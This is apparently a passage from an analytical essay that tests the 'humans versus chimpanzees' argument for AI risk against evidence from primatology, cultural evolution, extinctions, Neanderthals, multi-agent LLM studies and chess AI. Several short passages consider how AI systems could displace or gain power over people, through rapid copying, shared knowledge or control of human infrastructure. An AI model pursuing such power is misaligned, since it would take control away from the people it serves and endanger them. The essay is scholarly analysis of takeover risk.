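Chimpanzees do sometimes help others, though. Warneken, Hare and colleagues (2007), in *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children*, found that chimpanzees helped an unfamiliar person without a reward as much as human infants did. The chimpanzees also used a newly learned skill to help another chimpanzee get food. The review *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* cites such results against Tomasello's theory, and adds that the theory's evidence on children comes mainly from Western children. The remaining difference is narrower than a general lack of generosity. Three-year-olds seem to think that people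 who worked together should get equal shares, and nobody has found this in chimpanzees.

### Cooperation among rivals

The psychologist Malini Suchak and her colleagues thought earlier experiments had underrated chimpanzees by choosing their partners for them. They set up an apparatus beside the outdoor enclosure of 11 chimpanzees, where two or three had to act together to pull in a tray of food. Any animal could join in, push others aside or steal. Emory University's *Chimpanzees choose cooperation over competition* (2016) reports that the chimpanzees cooperated 3,565 times in 94 one-hour sessions, five times as often as they competed. They protested against thieves and refused to work next to freeloaders, and on 14 occasions a third chimpanzee intervened.

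Two years earlier, *Ape duos and trios* (Suchak, Eppley and colleagues, 2014) reported the same number of acts by a group of the same size, so the two papers probably describe the same sessions and aren't independent evidence. *Kea, Nestor notabilis, achieve cooperation in dyads, triads, and tetrads*, a study of cooperation in parrots, gives some separate evidence from a second group. It notes that 15 chimpanzees in a newly formed group succeeded less often than the established group, but still remarkably often.

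Schmidt and Tomasello, in *How chimpanzees cooperate*, replied that the design had removed the usual obstacles to cooperation, since the chimpanzees couldn't get the food alone and the apparatus had already divided it into portions. More than half of the attempts to take undeserved food succeeded. Third parties stepped in during fewer than 10 percent of the conflicts, and may have wanted the food themselves. Schmidt and Tomasello also say that chimpanzees would rather get food alone, but the evidence is less clear than they suggest. *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans* describes chimpanzees choosing to pull in food alone as often as with a partner when the amount was the same, which looks like indifference. Children in similar tests prefer to work together.

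The two sides agree about most of what the animals did. Chimpanzees cooperate readily when something outside them determines who gets what. In this experiment the apparatus determined this, whereas people divide rewards themselves through wages, contracts and agreed shares. Chimpanzees may therefore have much of the ability to cooperate but little ability to create the conditions for it, which human societies of millions depend on.

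### Telling a partner what he missed

Krupenye's film study left open whether apes would act on what someone else knew. In *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, Townrow and Krupenye (2025) tested this with three bonobos, which are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are. Each bonobo saw a treat go under one of several cups, and its human partner saw this only some of the time. The partner then asked where the food was and waited ten seconds (Smithsonian Magazine, *When Bonobos Know What You Don't, They'll Tell You*). The bonobo got the treat only if the partner found it.

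The bonobos pointed sooner and more often when their human partner had not seen the treat go under the cup. Slashdot's *Bonobos Can Tell When They Know Something You Don't*, which reposts a press report, gives averages of 1.5 seconds sooner and pointing in about 20 percent more trials, with 24 trials in each condition. Townrow and Krupenye registered their predictions in advance, so they are less likely to have picked out a chance pattern afterwards. The primatologist Catherine Crockford told Michigan Public (2025) that at least two of the three animals showed the effect.

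Tauzin and colleagues, in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, doubt that the bonobo result is strong evidence about apes in general. Their own samples were much larger, and their animals could not have relied on previous experience. They suggest that only humans spontaneously adjust what they communicate to what their partner knows, and do so in new situations. A bonobo used to people could have learned that someone who saw where the food was hidden will hand it over without help. The bonobos were also pointing to get food for themselves, whereas a person who warns a stranger about a bad road gains nothing by it. Much of what people learn from each other comes from being told things that don't benefit the teller.

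### Learning what nobody could invent

Some researchers think that apes never copy a technique. In their view, one ape's interest in a stone or a termite mound draws others to it, and each then works out the same method alone. If they are right, a skill that no ape could invent alone would never spread among apes.

van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, tested this with 66 chimpanzees living in two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia. They put a peanut dispenser in each group's enclosure. A chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer on a spring, hold the drawer open while dropping the ball into it, and let it slide back. About 75 balls lay around each machine. The chimpanzees clearly wanted the peanuts, since each group broke the lid off in the first week. Yet nobody worked the drawer in three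 months, and keepers found no balls inside during the eight months after that.

The researchers then trained one female from each group, in eight sessions of about 20 minutes, and let the others watch her over two months. Four chimpanzees in one group and ten in the other learned the skill. Rachel succeeded after watching nine times and went on to do it 926 times, while Renate watched 406 times and never succeeded. The researchers cautiously estimated that a chimpanzee that had seen ten successes would learn at least 5.6 times as fast as one that had seen none.

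In earlier models of copying, a tradition can last only if each skilled individual passes it on to more than one learner on average. In this study, the number of skilled animals rose from one to five in one group and from one to 11 in the other. Chimpanzees therefore seem able to meet that condition, at least with a machine that everyone could see and a demonstrator others tolerated. Nobody knows whether their young would learn the skill in turn.

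Van Leeuwen and colleagues leave open how the chimpanzees learned. The animals may have copied the whole sequence, or learned only that balls and drawers matter and worked out the rest. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools* reports a contrary result from the same sanctuary, where four chimpanzees did not learn the skill even though people gave them six different kinds of help. Four animals can't show what the species is unable to learn, but making a sharp flake requires precise blows that are hard to pick up by watching.

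### Improving on what others know

The chimpanzees in Zambia learned a finished technique and did not improve it. In 2012, Lewis Dean and his colleagues published an experiment that tested whether groups of young children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys could build on what they had learned. They gave each group a puzzle box with three stages, each of which built on the one before and gave a better reward. Several groups of children reached the last stage, but almost none of the chimpanzees and none of the monkeys did, despite having much more time. The children taught each other, copied each other's actions and sometimes gave away the stickers they had won. The chimpanzees and monkeys did very little of this.

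The children who received more of this help got further, which supports the idea that teaching and sharing drive accumulation but does not prove it, since quick learners may also attract more help. The box also suited the children, who had grown up with toys and containers made by other people.

In 2024, Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman argued that human culture is distinctive because it is open-ended, with each improvement making new ones possible, rather than because it accumulates. Some animals also accumulate improvements. Van Leeuwen and colleagues describe an experiment in which homing pigeons flew more efficient routes over several generations of partners, because each newcomer added something. But a pigeon's route can't become shorter than a straight line. Morgan and Feldman say that human culture is open-ended because people can hold a long sequence of steps in mind, with goals inside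 other goals.

The proposal that humans stand out because their culture can keep improving without limit gives more credit to individual minds. A group of faithful copiers could preserve the tools it had, but somebody must be able to imagine a ten-step tool before the group can copy it. The proposal is harder to test than the claim about copying, because no experiment can run long enough to show that a culture will never stop improving. Chimpanzee culture might look limited partly because people have watched it for only a few decades.

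### Whether larger groups know more

Henrich's model of copying predicts that larger groups will have more advanced skills, because their best learners are likely to be better. In 2013, Maxime Derex and his colleagues tested this with a computer game in which groups of different sizes had to build a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net. Members of larger groups did better at both, and small groups tended to lose the skill of making the net. The game shows that group size can matter when everyone can see everyone else's results, but in a real population people see only a few neighbours.

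In 2010, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing tools of ten Pacific island societies and found that larger populations had more kinds of tools, and more complex ones. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found the same in 40 farming and herding societies, though they note that earlier tests had given conflicting results.

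Tasmania is the most famous case. Rising seas cut it off from mainland Australia at the end of the last ice age. When Europeans arrived, a few thousand people lived there with a much simpler set of tools than the mainlanders had, and archaeologists have found bone tools that their ancestors made and later gave up. In 2004, Henrich used his model to argue that isolation left too few learners to sustain difficult skills, which slowly disappeared. A rival explanation is that the Tasmanians stopped making some tools because they no longer needed them. It is hard to tell from the archaeological record which happened.

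*Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) showed that the effect of population size in these models also depends on how one defines a complex skill. Population size mattered much less under the economist Herbert Simon's definition, which bases complexity on the way many parts depend on one another. The paper adds that the available evidence cannot show which definition is right.

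In 2016, Krist Vaesen, Mark Collard and two colleagues criticized the models more broadly, arguing that they rely on poorly supported assumptions about human copying, such as that everybody learns from the most skilled person. They also argued that hunter-gatherer societies do not show the expected link between population and tools, though Collard had earlier found it among farmers and herders.

Better tools can also increase the population by feeding more people. The model in *Greater than the sum of its parts?* allows for this, and for separate populations that meet and combine their inventions. In that model, small changes in population have disproportionately large effects on the number of skills. In Henrich's model, the benefit of a larger population grows with its logarithm, so going from a thousand people to a million only doubles the term for group size. Estimates of how much a larger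 group gains therefore depend heavily on the model, and there is not yet enough evidence to choose between them.

There is reasonable evidence that group size has some effect on human power, but not that more people always means more power. China and India had far more people than Britain when Britain industrialized. Trade, writing and institutions affect how many people can learn from one another.

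### Able people without the local culture

The Burke and Wills expedition shows how capable people can struggle without local knowledge. In 1860, Robert O'Hara Burke and William Wills set out from Melbourne to cross Australia from south to north. Wills was a trained surveyor, and the party had camels, wagons and a large stock of food. They nearly reached the north coast, but on the way back they got stranded at Cooper Creek with very little to eat.

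The Yandruwandha people lived there and ate well. They fished and made flour from nardoo, a fern that is harmful unless prepared properly. The explorers gathered and ground nardoo themselves and grew weaker even when they had plenty of it. Burke and Wills died in mid-1861. Their companion John King went to live with the Yandruwandha and survived until a rescue party found him.

Henrich uses this story to support his view. It illustrates that view well because the two groups had the same kind of brain and lived in the same place, so only their culture differed. The explorers may have died because they skipped steps that make nardoo safe, but hunger, cold and exhaustion may have killed them even without nardoo poisoning.

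King survived because the Yandruwandha fed him, not because he mastered local techniques within a few weeks, so he owed his life to their generosity as much as to their knowledge. The story is also not evidence against premise 3 as a claim about species. Unlike a chimpanzee, a person stranded at Cooper Creek could have joined the Yandruwandha and eventually learned to live as they did.

### Groups of AI agents

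If human power comes largely from groups, it matters whether AI systems gain as much from working together as humans do. This is hard to test because a group of agents usually does more computing than one agent, and extra computing helps even without cooperation.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave one agent and various teams of agents the same number of thinking tokens, the units of text in which a model writes out its reasoning. On questions that required connecting several facts, the single agent matched or beat the teams across three families of models.

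Their explanation comes from a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let *A* be the correct answer, *C* the material one agent has read, and *M* the message it sends to a colleague. Since the colleague learns about *C* only through *M*, the information that *M* carries about *A* can't exceed the information in *C*:

*I*(*A*; *M*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *C*)

A summary can omit useful facts but can't add any that its source lacked, so a single agent that uses everything it has read should do at least as well as a team whose members pass each other summaries. Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up when the single agent starts to lose track of a long text, and so no longer uses all of it, or when the team is allowed to use more computation.

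*PACE* (2026) pools published comparisons between teams of AI agents and single agents. In 358 comparisons with a single agent that answered once, teams scored 0.032 lower on average and were ahead 37 percent of the time. In 360 comparisons with a single agent that could make several attempts, teams scored 0.051 lower on average and were ahead 24 percent of the time. One study supplied 180 of the first 358 comparisons, and if each study counts equally, the teams' deficit in that set falls to 0.010, which is close to a tie.

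The averages combine results that varied with the token budget and the type of task. In Tran and Kiela's results, teams were 0.077 ahead when each system had only 100 thinking tokens, which cut off a single agent's reasoning. The single agent was 0.012 ahead at 500 tokens and 0.023 to 0.035 ahead between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens. *PACE* also reports that teams did better at searching financial documents, where agents can work in parallel, and worse at software and planning tasks where each step depends on the last.

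Long tasks can also favour a team because a single agent may make more errors as its text grows longer. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) compares those errors with the ones introduced when one agent hands work to another. Suppose an agent gets 1 percent of steps wrong at first, but 3 percent after the twentieth step. Using a fresh agent for every step would avoid the rise, but each handoff would add 1 percent, for a total of 2 percent. Over 20 steps, the single agent finishes without error 82 percent of the time and the team 67 percent. From 40 steps on, the team does better, and over 100 steps it succeeds 13 percent of the time compared with 7 percent for the single agent. If the single agent's error rate rose only to 1.5 percent, the team would never do better.

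The same paper cites researchers who completed a million-step task without any error by dividing it into single steps. A system needs an error rate below about one in 1.4 million per step to have even a 50 percent chance of doing that, and no single agent comes close. Single steps are also easy to repeat, so several agents can do the same one and compare answers. The result shows how much a group can gain when someone has already worked out how to divide the job, but most valuable work does not come already divided into a million pieces that a system can do separately.

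Agents can also work in parallel, so a fair comparison of computing costs doesn't fully capture what matters for power. If each of a thousand documents takes an hour to read, one agent needs about six weeks to read them all, while a thousand agents need an hour plus some time to combine their notes. A small loss in efficiency would hardly matter to anyone who could afford the chips.

These experiments all test something like whether a committee solves a problem better than its best member. Human groups gained most of their advantage over many generations, and agents working on a single task have no time to accumulate anything. A closer test would let a population of agents work on thousands of problems while keeping and revising a shared stock of methods, then compare them on new problems with agents that lack those methods. The copies' lack of variety would probably matter too. *Effective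 population size for culturally evolving traits* shows that when many learn from one source, a population can behave culturally like a much smaller one. Large numbers of agents have already coordinated without being told to, so such a population could begin to form before anyone sets out to test it.

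## What counts as species dominance and what caused it

Whether individuals or groups made humans powerful also depends on how a writer defines power. Premise 2 states that humans hold vastly more power than chimpanzees, which is true by every common measure of dominance. The same measures give conflicting results for ants, bacteria and cattle. They also give different dates for the start of human dominance, and each date supports a different explanation.

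### Four measures

The simplest measure of dominance is weight. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates that all living things together contain about 550 gigatonnes (billions of tonnes) of carbon. Plants account for 450 gigatonnes, bacteria for about 70, and humans for 0.06, roughly a hundredth of one percent of the total. The figure for bacteria could be wrong by a factor of ten, but even 7 gigatonnes would be more than a hundred times the human figure. Livestock, at 0.1, outweigh humans, and Antarctic krill, a single species, comes close to humans at 0.05.

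Later estimates have changed some of the numbers but not this order, and by weight humans stand out only among large animals. *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues, 2023) lowered the figure for insects, spiders and their relatives on land from 0.2 gigatonnes to about 0.15, close to that of humans and livestock together. *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth* (Schultheiss, Nooten and colleagues, 2022) puts the number of ants at about 20 quadrillion, or some 2.5 million per person, but their weight at only a fifth of humanity's.

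Milo and his team (2025) instead measured how much living mass moves around the planet, and how far. Humans move about 40 times as much as all wild birds, land arthropods and wild land mammals combined. Walking accounts for only about 15 percent of the human total, so this measure mostly reflects travel by vehicle.

The second measure is the share of plant growth that people take. *Quantifying and mapping the human appropriation of net primary production* (Haberl, Erb and colleagues, 2007) calls it a prominent measure of "human domination of the biosphere". Researchers estimate how much would grow on land if nobody used it, then subtract what people leave for other species. *A global land-use data cube 1992–2020* (Matej, Weidinger and colleagues, 2025) puts potential growth in 2020 at 62.3 gigatonnes of carbon. People harvested 10.3 gigatonnes and prevented another 1.4 by converting land,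 for a total of 19 percent. The share ranged from 13 percent in Russia and Central Asia to 36 percent in Europe. Earlier estimates, which defined the human share differently, were as high as 40 percent (*Ecological science and tomorrow's world*).

This measure can stay the same even when human control increases greatly. Suppose a field would naturally grow 10 tonnes of plants a year, and a farmer harvests 8 and leaves 2, taking 80 percent. If fertilizer raises the harvest to 16 tonnes and the farmer still leaves 2, the share is still 80 percent, because other species still get 2 tonnes instead of the natural 10. Livestock eat much of what people take, and bacteria and fungi break down much of the rest.

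Geographic range is the third measure. Humans live on every continent, though in Antarctica only with supplies from elsewhere. Ants live in every land biome except the polar regions (Fayle and Klimes, 2022, *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance*). Bacteria have the widest range, and about 90 percent of their mass lies deep underground or beneath the seafloor. Livestock production occupies more than a quarter of the world's land, but people chose where to put the animals.

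The fourth measure is the ability to decide whether other species survive. Species are now going extinct at 100 to 1,000 times the natural rate, according to *Economic factors underlying biodiversity loss*. People can also reverse a decline. Europe's bison population has grown more than 160-fold since the 1960s, and *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) attributes such recoveries to greater public tolerance of large animals. The aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, is extinct, but cattle are among the animal groups with the greatest total mass on Earth because people want beef and milk.

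| Measure | Humans | Ants | Bacteria | Livestock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomass, gigatonnes of carbon | 0.06 | 0.012 | 70 | 0.1 |
| Use of plant growth on land | Take or prevent 19 percent | No comparable estimate | Decompose much of the rest | Eat much of the human share |
| Range | Every continent | All land biomes except polar ones | Almost everywhere | Wherever people keep them |
| Deciding which species survive | Yes, for most large animals | No | No | No |

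The AI argument depends on the fourth measure. An AI could control people without weighing much or eating anything, while cattle have enormous biomass but no say in their own future. However, a species can cause extinctions without deciding to. More than two billion years ago, bacteria began filling the air with oxygen, which probably killed many organisms that could not tolerate it. An AI that could destroy people would put them in grave danger, whether or not it ever made a decision about them.

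Human power over other species is also uneven. People can save or exterminate gorillas, but they have failed to get rid of rats and would die without bacteria. Humans have the most control over animals that are large, few and slow to breed. Humans are large and slow to breed too, but there are more than eight billion of them, so gorillas are an imperfect guide to how easily something else could control people.

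### When dominance began

Human dominance is recent when measured by weight. In the 1850s, wild mammals weighed about as much as people and their domesticated mammals combined, at about 200 million tonnes each, according to *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025). People and their domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes, while the wild total has fallen by more than half. The human population was probably only a few million before farming, about 600 million in 1700, and passed 6 billion around 2000.

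Yet those few million people may have transformed the animal world. In *Body size downgrading of mammals over the late Quaternary* (2018), Smith, Elliott Smith and colleagues compared the mammals that died out in the past 125,000 years with those that survived. The extinct species were typically 100 to 1,000 times heavier. In fossils from the previous 65 million years, the team found no extinctions so concentrated among large animals, and no sign that temperature changes had ever made large animals more likely to die out. In North America, the average mass of a land mammal species fell from 98 kilograms to 7.6 after people arrived.

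The same team found that African mammals were already about half as heavy on average as those of Eurasia and the Americas 125,000 years ago, although larger landmasses usually have larger animals. They suspect that earlier human species had long been killing off Africa's largest mammals, and conclude that the effect was "not specific to *H. sapiens*". This is the weakest part of their case, because they had no population figures for those species and inferred the hunting from the animals' sizes.

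Newer work has strengthened the evidence that *Homo sapiens* caused the extinctions of large animals. Svenning and colleagues report that only 11 of 57 species of plant-eating land mammals weighing a tonne or more survived to the year 1000. Most of Australia's losses of large animals came between 60,000 and 40,000 years ago. Those in the Americas began 20,000 to 15,000 years ago and continued until as late as 7,000 to 5,000 years ago, while New Zealand's came only about 600 years ago. Earlier ice ages were just as severe but caused no similar losses. In Australia and eastern North America, the spores of fungi that grow on dung became scarce while the climate was fairly stable, which suggests that large animals had already declined.

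A genetic study supports this account. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* used the genomes of 139 surviving large mammal species to estimate their past population sizes. More than 90 percent of the species had declined steeply, starting between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago. The study and the review come from overlapping teams, so they are not fully independent. Some researchers also still blame climate for particular extinctions, such as the woolly mammoth's.

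Estimates of how many animals lived before people spread are much less certain. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* challenges the figure Bar-On and colleagues used for wild land mammals, 0.02 gigatonnes of carbon. One alternative calculation in the genetic study gave about 3 gigatonnes, 150 times as much, but this is probably too high because it exceeds the total for all animals alive today.

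A small human population can exterminate large animals because large animals breed slowly. If a herd can grow by at most 3 percent a year and hunters kill 4 percent, it shrinks by about 1 percent a year, and a thousand animals fall to ten in less than 500 years. No hunter would see much change in one lifetime, so these people could wipe out a species long before they kept records that would have shown the decline.

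The likely explanation depends on when dominance began. If it began with earlier human species, a modest gain in planning, together with weapons and cooperative hunting, was enough, and dominance did not require a brain like ours. If it began with the spread of *Homo sapiens* in roughly the past 70,000 years, language, better weapons or larger networks are more likely causes, because brains of about the modern size already existed. If it began with farming or with coal, the brain had hardly changed, so accumulated knowledge and energy must explain it. The chimpanzee-human argument fits the earliest date best, but dominance then meant the power to kill large, slow-breeding animals, which is much less than people can do today.

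### Causes other than intelligence

Some of the causes were physical. *Australopithecus* walked upright more than three million years ago with a brain about the size of a chimpanzee's, so free hands came long before large brains. Humans also have longer thumbs relative to their fingers than chimpanzees do, which gives them a more precise grip. An adult chimpanzee is stronger than a person but throws badly. In 2013, Neil Roach and his colleagues showed that the human shoulder stores energy like a spring as the arm goes back, and argued that this ability dates from about two million years ago. Throwing stones or spears lets a person injure a dangerous animal from beyond its reach.

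Fire gave people warmth, protection and cooked food, and later pottery and metal. Dolphins have large brains and learn from one another, but they could not light a fire under water however intelligent they were.

Stored energy matters most for humans' recent power. *Ecological science and tomorrow's world* estimates that hunter-gatherers spent about a tenth of a calorie to obtain each calorie of food. By 1900, farmers in developed countries were spending about one, and modern farming can use ten or more, mostly from fossil fuels. To build an industrial economy, people had to find a use for coal and also have coal within reach.

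People also depended on which species lived near them. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), the geographer Jared Diamond counted 14 large mammals that people domesticated before the twentieth century, 13 of which came from Eurasia. The Americas had lost their horses and all but two of their camel relatives in the earlier extinctions, so the first Americans may have helped destroy animals that their descendants could have tamed. Living close to livestock also exposed Eurasians to diseases such as measles, which killed a large part of the population of the Americas after 1492. These deaths helped the European conquerors more than any difference in ability did.

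Domesticated animals, fuel and disease explain differences in power between human societies better than they explain the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Chimpanzees have lived among wild grasses, dry wood and other animals for millions of years without farming, lighting fires or keeping herds. Human hands and throwing ability do help explain that gap, because a chimpanzee with a human mind would still struggle to knap a spear point or throw the spear. Humans needed intelligence to use all these advantages, but intelligence did not create them.

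### The Neanderthals as a test

Neanderthals are a better test of premise 3 than chimpanzees because they had brains as large as ours, human hands, fire and spears. They lived in Europe and western Asia for several hundred thousand years and disappeared about 40,000 years ago, a few thousand years after *Homo sapiens* spread through Europe.

One explanation is that Neanderthal brains were organized differently. Neanderthal skulls were longer and lower, and some researchers think this left less room for the regions that support planning and social life. In 2022, Anneline Pinson and her colleagues reported that the modern human version of the gene TKTL1, whose protein differs from the Neanderthal one by a single amino acid, led to more neurons in experiments on animals and lab-grown brain tissue. Other researchers replied that some living people carry the Neanderthal version, apparently without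 harm. If a difference of this kind was decisive, it would strongly support the idea that a slight mental advantage can have enormous consequences.

Another explanation is that there were more modern humans. Smith and colleagues cite an estimate that the population of western Europe grew tenfold during the transition from Neanderthals to modern humans. The estimate compares Neanderthals with the people who came after them, so the growth could be a result of the replacement and not its cause. In simulations Krist Vaesen and colleagues published in 2019, inbreeding, difficulty finding mates and bad luck could wipe out small Neanderthal populations, even if they were mentally and culturally identical to modern humans. Oren Kolodny and Marcus Feldman found in 2017 that repeated migration from Africa could have led to the replacement by chance alone.

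Climate, disease and interbreeding may also have played a part. A severe cold period began around the time the Neanderthals disappeared, and newcomers from Africa may have carried diseases that were new to the Neanderthals. Interbreeding left people whose ancestors come from outside Africa with about 2 percent Neanderthal DNA.

Modern humans' advantage over Neanderthals could have been small. If their numbers had grown 5 percent faster than the Neanderthals' in each generation, they would have gone from one percent as many as the Neanderthals to a hundred times as many in about 190 generations, or 4,700 years. That is within the 2,600 to 5,400 years that Tom Higham and his colleagues estimated in 2014 for the two groups' overlap in Europe. A slightly higher rate of child survival would have been enough, and fossils cannot show whether it came from intelligence, clothing or better contact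 with neighbouring groups.

Timing counts against an explanation based only on brains. Modern humans lived in what is now Israel about 100,000 years ago, but Neanderthals were living in the same region tens of thousands of years later. If modern humans had a decisive inborn advantage, they took a long time to benefit from it. Something else may have had to change first, such as their weapons, their numbers or the connections between their groups. Or their brains may still have been evolving.

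The case therefore weakens premise 3, because one human species replaced another without any clear lead in intelligence. But it offers little reassurance about AI, because if numbers or better connections were enough to replace the Neanderthals, AI systems that could multiply quickly and share what they knew might not need to be much more intelligent than people to displace them.

### Removing one cause at a time

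One way to compare causes is to imagine human history without each one in turn. Nobody can run the experiment, so the answers are judgements, but they are easier to defend for some causes than for others.

| What to remove | What would remain | Does dominance survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Individual cognition, reduced to a chimpanzee's | Sociable apes with skilful hands but little worth teaching | No |
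| Cooperation beyond close family | Clever families without large hunts, trade or states | No, except perhaps locally |
| Inherited knowledge | People who must rediscover fire and tools in every generation | No |
| Physical traits such as hands and upright walking | Talkative, intelligent animals that can make very little | Probably not |
| Livestock, crops and fossil fuels | Skilled hunter-gatherers | Partly: over large animals, but not over most of the land |

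The third row's pessimism is plausible because some knowledge is hard for even intelligent people to rediscover. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, and people make it safe by soaking and toasting it. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* of culture reports that the amounts that cause slow poisoning are too small to taste. A sensible cook who dropped a tedious step would notice nothing wrong for years, so following custom is safer here than reasoning alone.

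The causes also depend on one another. *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning* reports that in its simulations, social learning takes hold only when agents have an intermediate amount of knowledge, because those that know too little have nothing reliable to teach and those that know a great deal hardly need to learn from others. In *The origins of human cumulative culture*, Migliano and Vinicius (2022) argue that hunter-gatherers' habit of living with unrelated people and moving between camps created the conditions in which teaching and accurate copying evolved. So without cooperation, much of human cognition might not have evolved either.

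If dominance needed all four of the causes in the first four rows, there may be no answer to which mattered most, just as nobody could split the effects of brain and culture into shares. Removing any one cause would have prevented dominance, so each could be given 100 percent of the credit, for a total of 400 percent.

We can still ask what caused the difference between two particular cases, and the answer depends on which conditions varied. Investigators blame a house fire on the match and not the oxygen, because the houses that didn't burn had oxygen too. If a fire broke out in a factory chamber that was full of sparks but normally kept free of oxygen, they would blame the leak that let oxygen in. Between a farmer of ten thousand years ago and an engineer today, knowledge and energy differ, but the brain hardly does. Humans and chimpanzees differ in all four causes at once, so we cannot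 learn from that comparison what a gain in intelligence would do alone.

Premise 3 is therefore defensible if it means that humans would not have become powerful without their greater intelligence, but too strong if it means that intelligence by itself explains human power. The argument about AI needs an intermediate claim, that adding intelligence would bring more power when the other conditions are already present. Early humans lacked the libraries, factories and power grids that now provide those conditions. An AI that could use them would not have to spend a hundred thousand years building them. But people control them at present, so an AI could gain power through them only to the extent that people let it or failed to stop it.

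## How wide the range of human ability is

People who share the same libraries, factories and power grids still differ in ability. Comparing them is the nearest thing to a test of what extra intelligence adds when the other conditions are in place. It also tests the conclusion that a machine matching the least able people would soon outdo everyone.

### Three distances

Yudkowsky draws a line on which the village idiot stands almost next to Einstein, but the line shows only how much their brains differ in design. Readers can easily confuse this difference with how much better Einstein does at the tasks people care about, or with how many years developers need to get from a machine that matches the village idiot to one that matches Einstein.

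Yudkowsky's 2008 essay gives no number of years, but many readers turned the line into a forecast. Scott Alexander spells out the forecast in his Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). If AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, it might match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

In an online exchange in 2025, Yudkowsky acknowledged that he had underestimated how long AI would take to get from apparent village idiot to apparent Einstein. He added that the delay was less than 7 percent of AI's 75-year history, or about five years, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only in 2024.

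The claim about design could still be right. But it supports a claim about time only if small changes are also easy to find, and a programmer can spend weeks tracking down a fault in a single line of code.

It is also not clear that human brains differ only slightly in design. Alexander cites a sample of 46 men whose brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, and gives a range of 275 to 500 for chimpanzees. The largest and smallest of the men's brains therefore differed by 450 cubic centimetres, nearly as much as the 550 between the smallest of them and the largest chimpanzee brain. However, Alexander calls brain size a very weak stand-in for intelligence.

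Measuring a gap in performance requires a scale, and there may be no single scale for intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that intelligence cannot grow exponentially if minds do not fall into a linear order. Single skills are easier to measure. Chess players, for example, agreed on a scale long ago.

### Chess

Under the Elo system, a player rated *d* points below their opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)) of the game points, or about 9 percent when *d* is 400. Vinding puts a complete beginner at about 300, a novice at 800 and an expert at 2,000 to 2,199. The highest rating anyone has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882.

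Computers could beat novices at chess in the 1950s, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* gives Kasparov's rating as 2,795. Vinding concludes that computers took more than four decades to cross the human range, during which computing power grew a millionfold.

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) gives a slightly longer figure, 49 years. It starts in 1957, when a program had a rating of about 800, though Katja Grace, whose group published the paper, could not find the original source for that number. Winning one match does not prove that a machine is the stronger player, but by ratings a program first passed every human in 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2,902. The average gain over the period was 43 points a year.

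Even the upper part of the range took chess programs a long time to cross. They were playing tournament chess at expert level by 1978, 19 years before Deep Blue's victory. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* starts its record of programs on ordinary computers in 1984, with a rating of 1,631, and shows them passing the best humans in 2005. In the 1990s, many strong players still believed the approach would never reach the world champion's level, because programs were good at short tactics but bad at planning.

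The decades that chess took are not a direct guide to how long other skills will take, because computing power now grows much faster. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a millionfold increase would take between eight and a half and ten years. A range of ability that took chess programmers 49 years to cross might therefore take today's developers less than a decade, even if the range itself is no narrower.

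Vinding also argues that the range is wide compared with the room for improvement above it. He cites estimates that a perfect chess player would have a rating of about 3,600, some 700 points above Carlsen, who is more than 2,500 points above a beginner. Engines have since reached that rating. AI Impacts found a top rating of 3,558 in July 2020, and a more recent figure for Stockfish is 3,644. Either the ceiling is higher than estimated, or engine ratings have drifted away from the human scale because engines now play mostly against each other.

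A chess engine rated 3,644 leads Carlsen by 762 points, less than a third of his lead over a beginner. But chess may exaggerate how small the machine's lead is relative to the human range. Perfect play very probably leads to a draw, so no one can often beat a player close to perfection, and ratings bunch together near the top. Medicine and engineering have no such known limit. Practice also accounts for much of Carlsen's lead over a beginner, who can gain hundreds of points from lessons without any change in brain design.

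### Other games and skills

AI Impacts has collected similar figures for other tasks. The start and end points differ, so the table is only a rough comparison.

| Task | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best human rating, 2006 | 49 |
| Checkers | Respectable amateur, 1952 | Win over the second-highest-rated player ever, 1994 | About 40 |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Superhuman, 2017 | Over 30 |
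| StarCraft, a strategy video game | Beginner | High professional | About 20 |
| Labelling ImageNet photographs | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 |
| Jeopardy, a television quiz | Weaker champions | Above the best champion, 2011 | 2 to 3 |

The Jeopardy figure covers only the top of the range, and AI Impacts guesses that crossing all of it would have taken at least a decade. ImageNet is the real exception. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), programs took more than 14 years to reach an untrained person's level but only three more to match a trained one. People may differ less at recognizing photographs, which everyone practises from birth, than at board games, which most people never study. Most of the slow cases are games, and AI Impacts warns in *The range of human intelligence* that other skills may behave differently.

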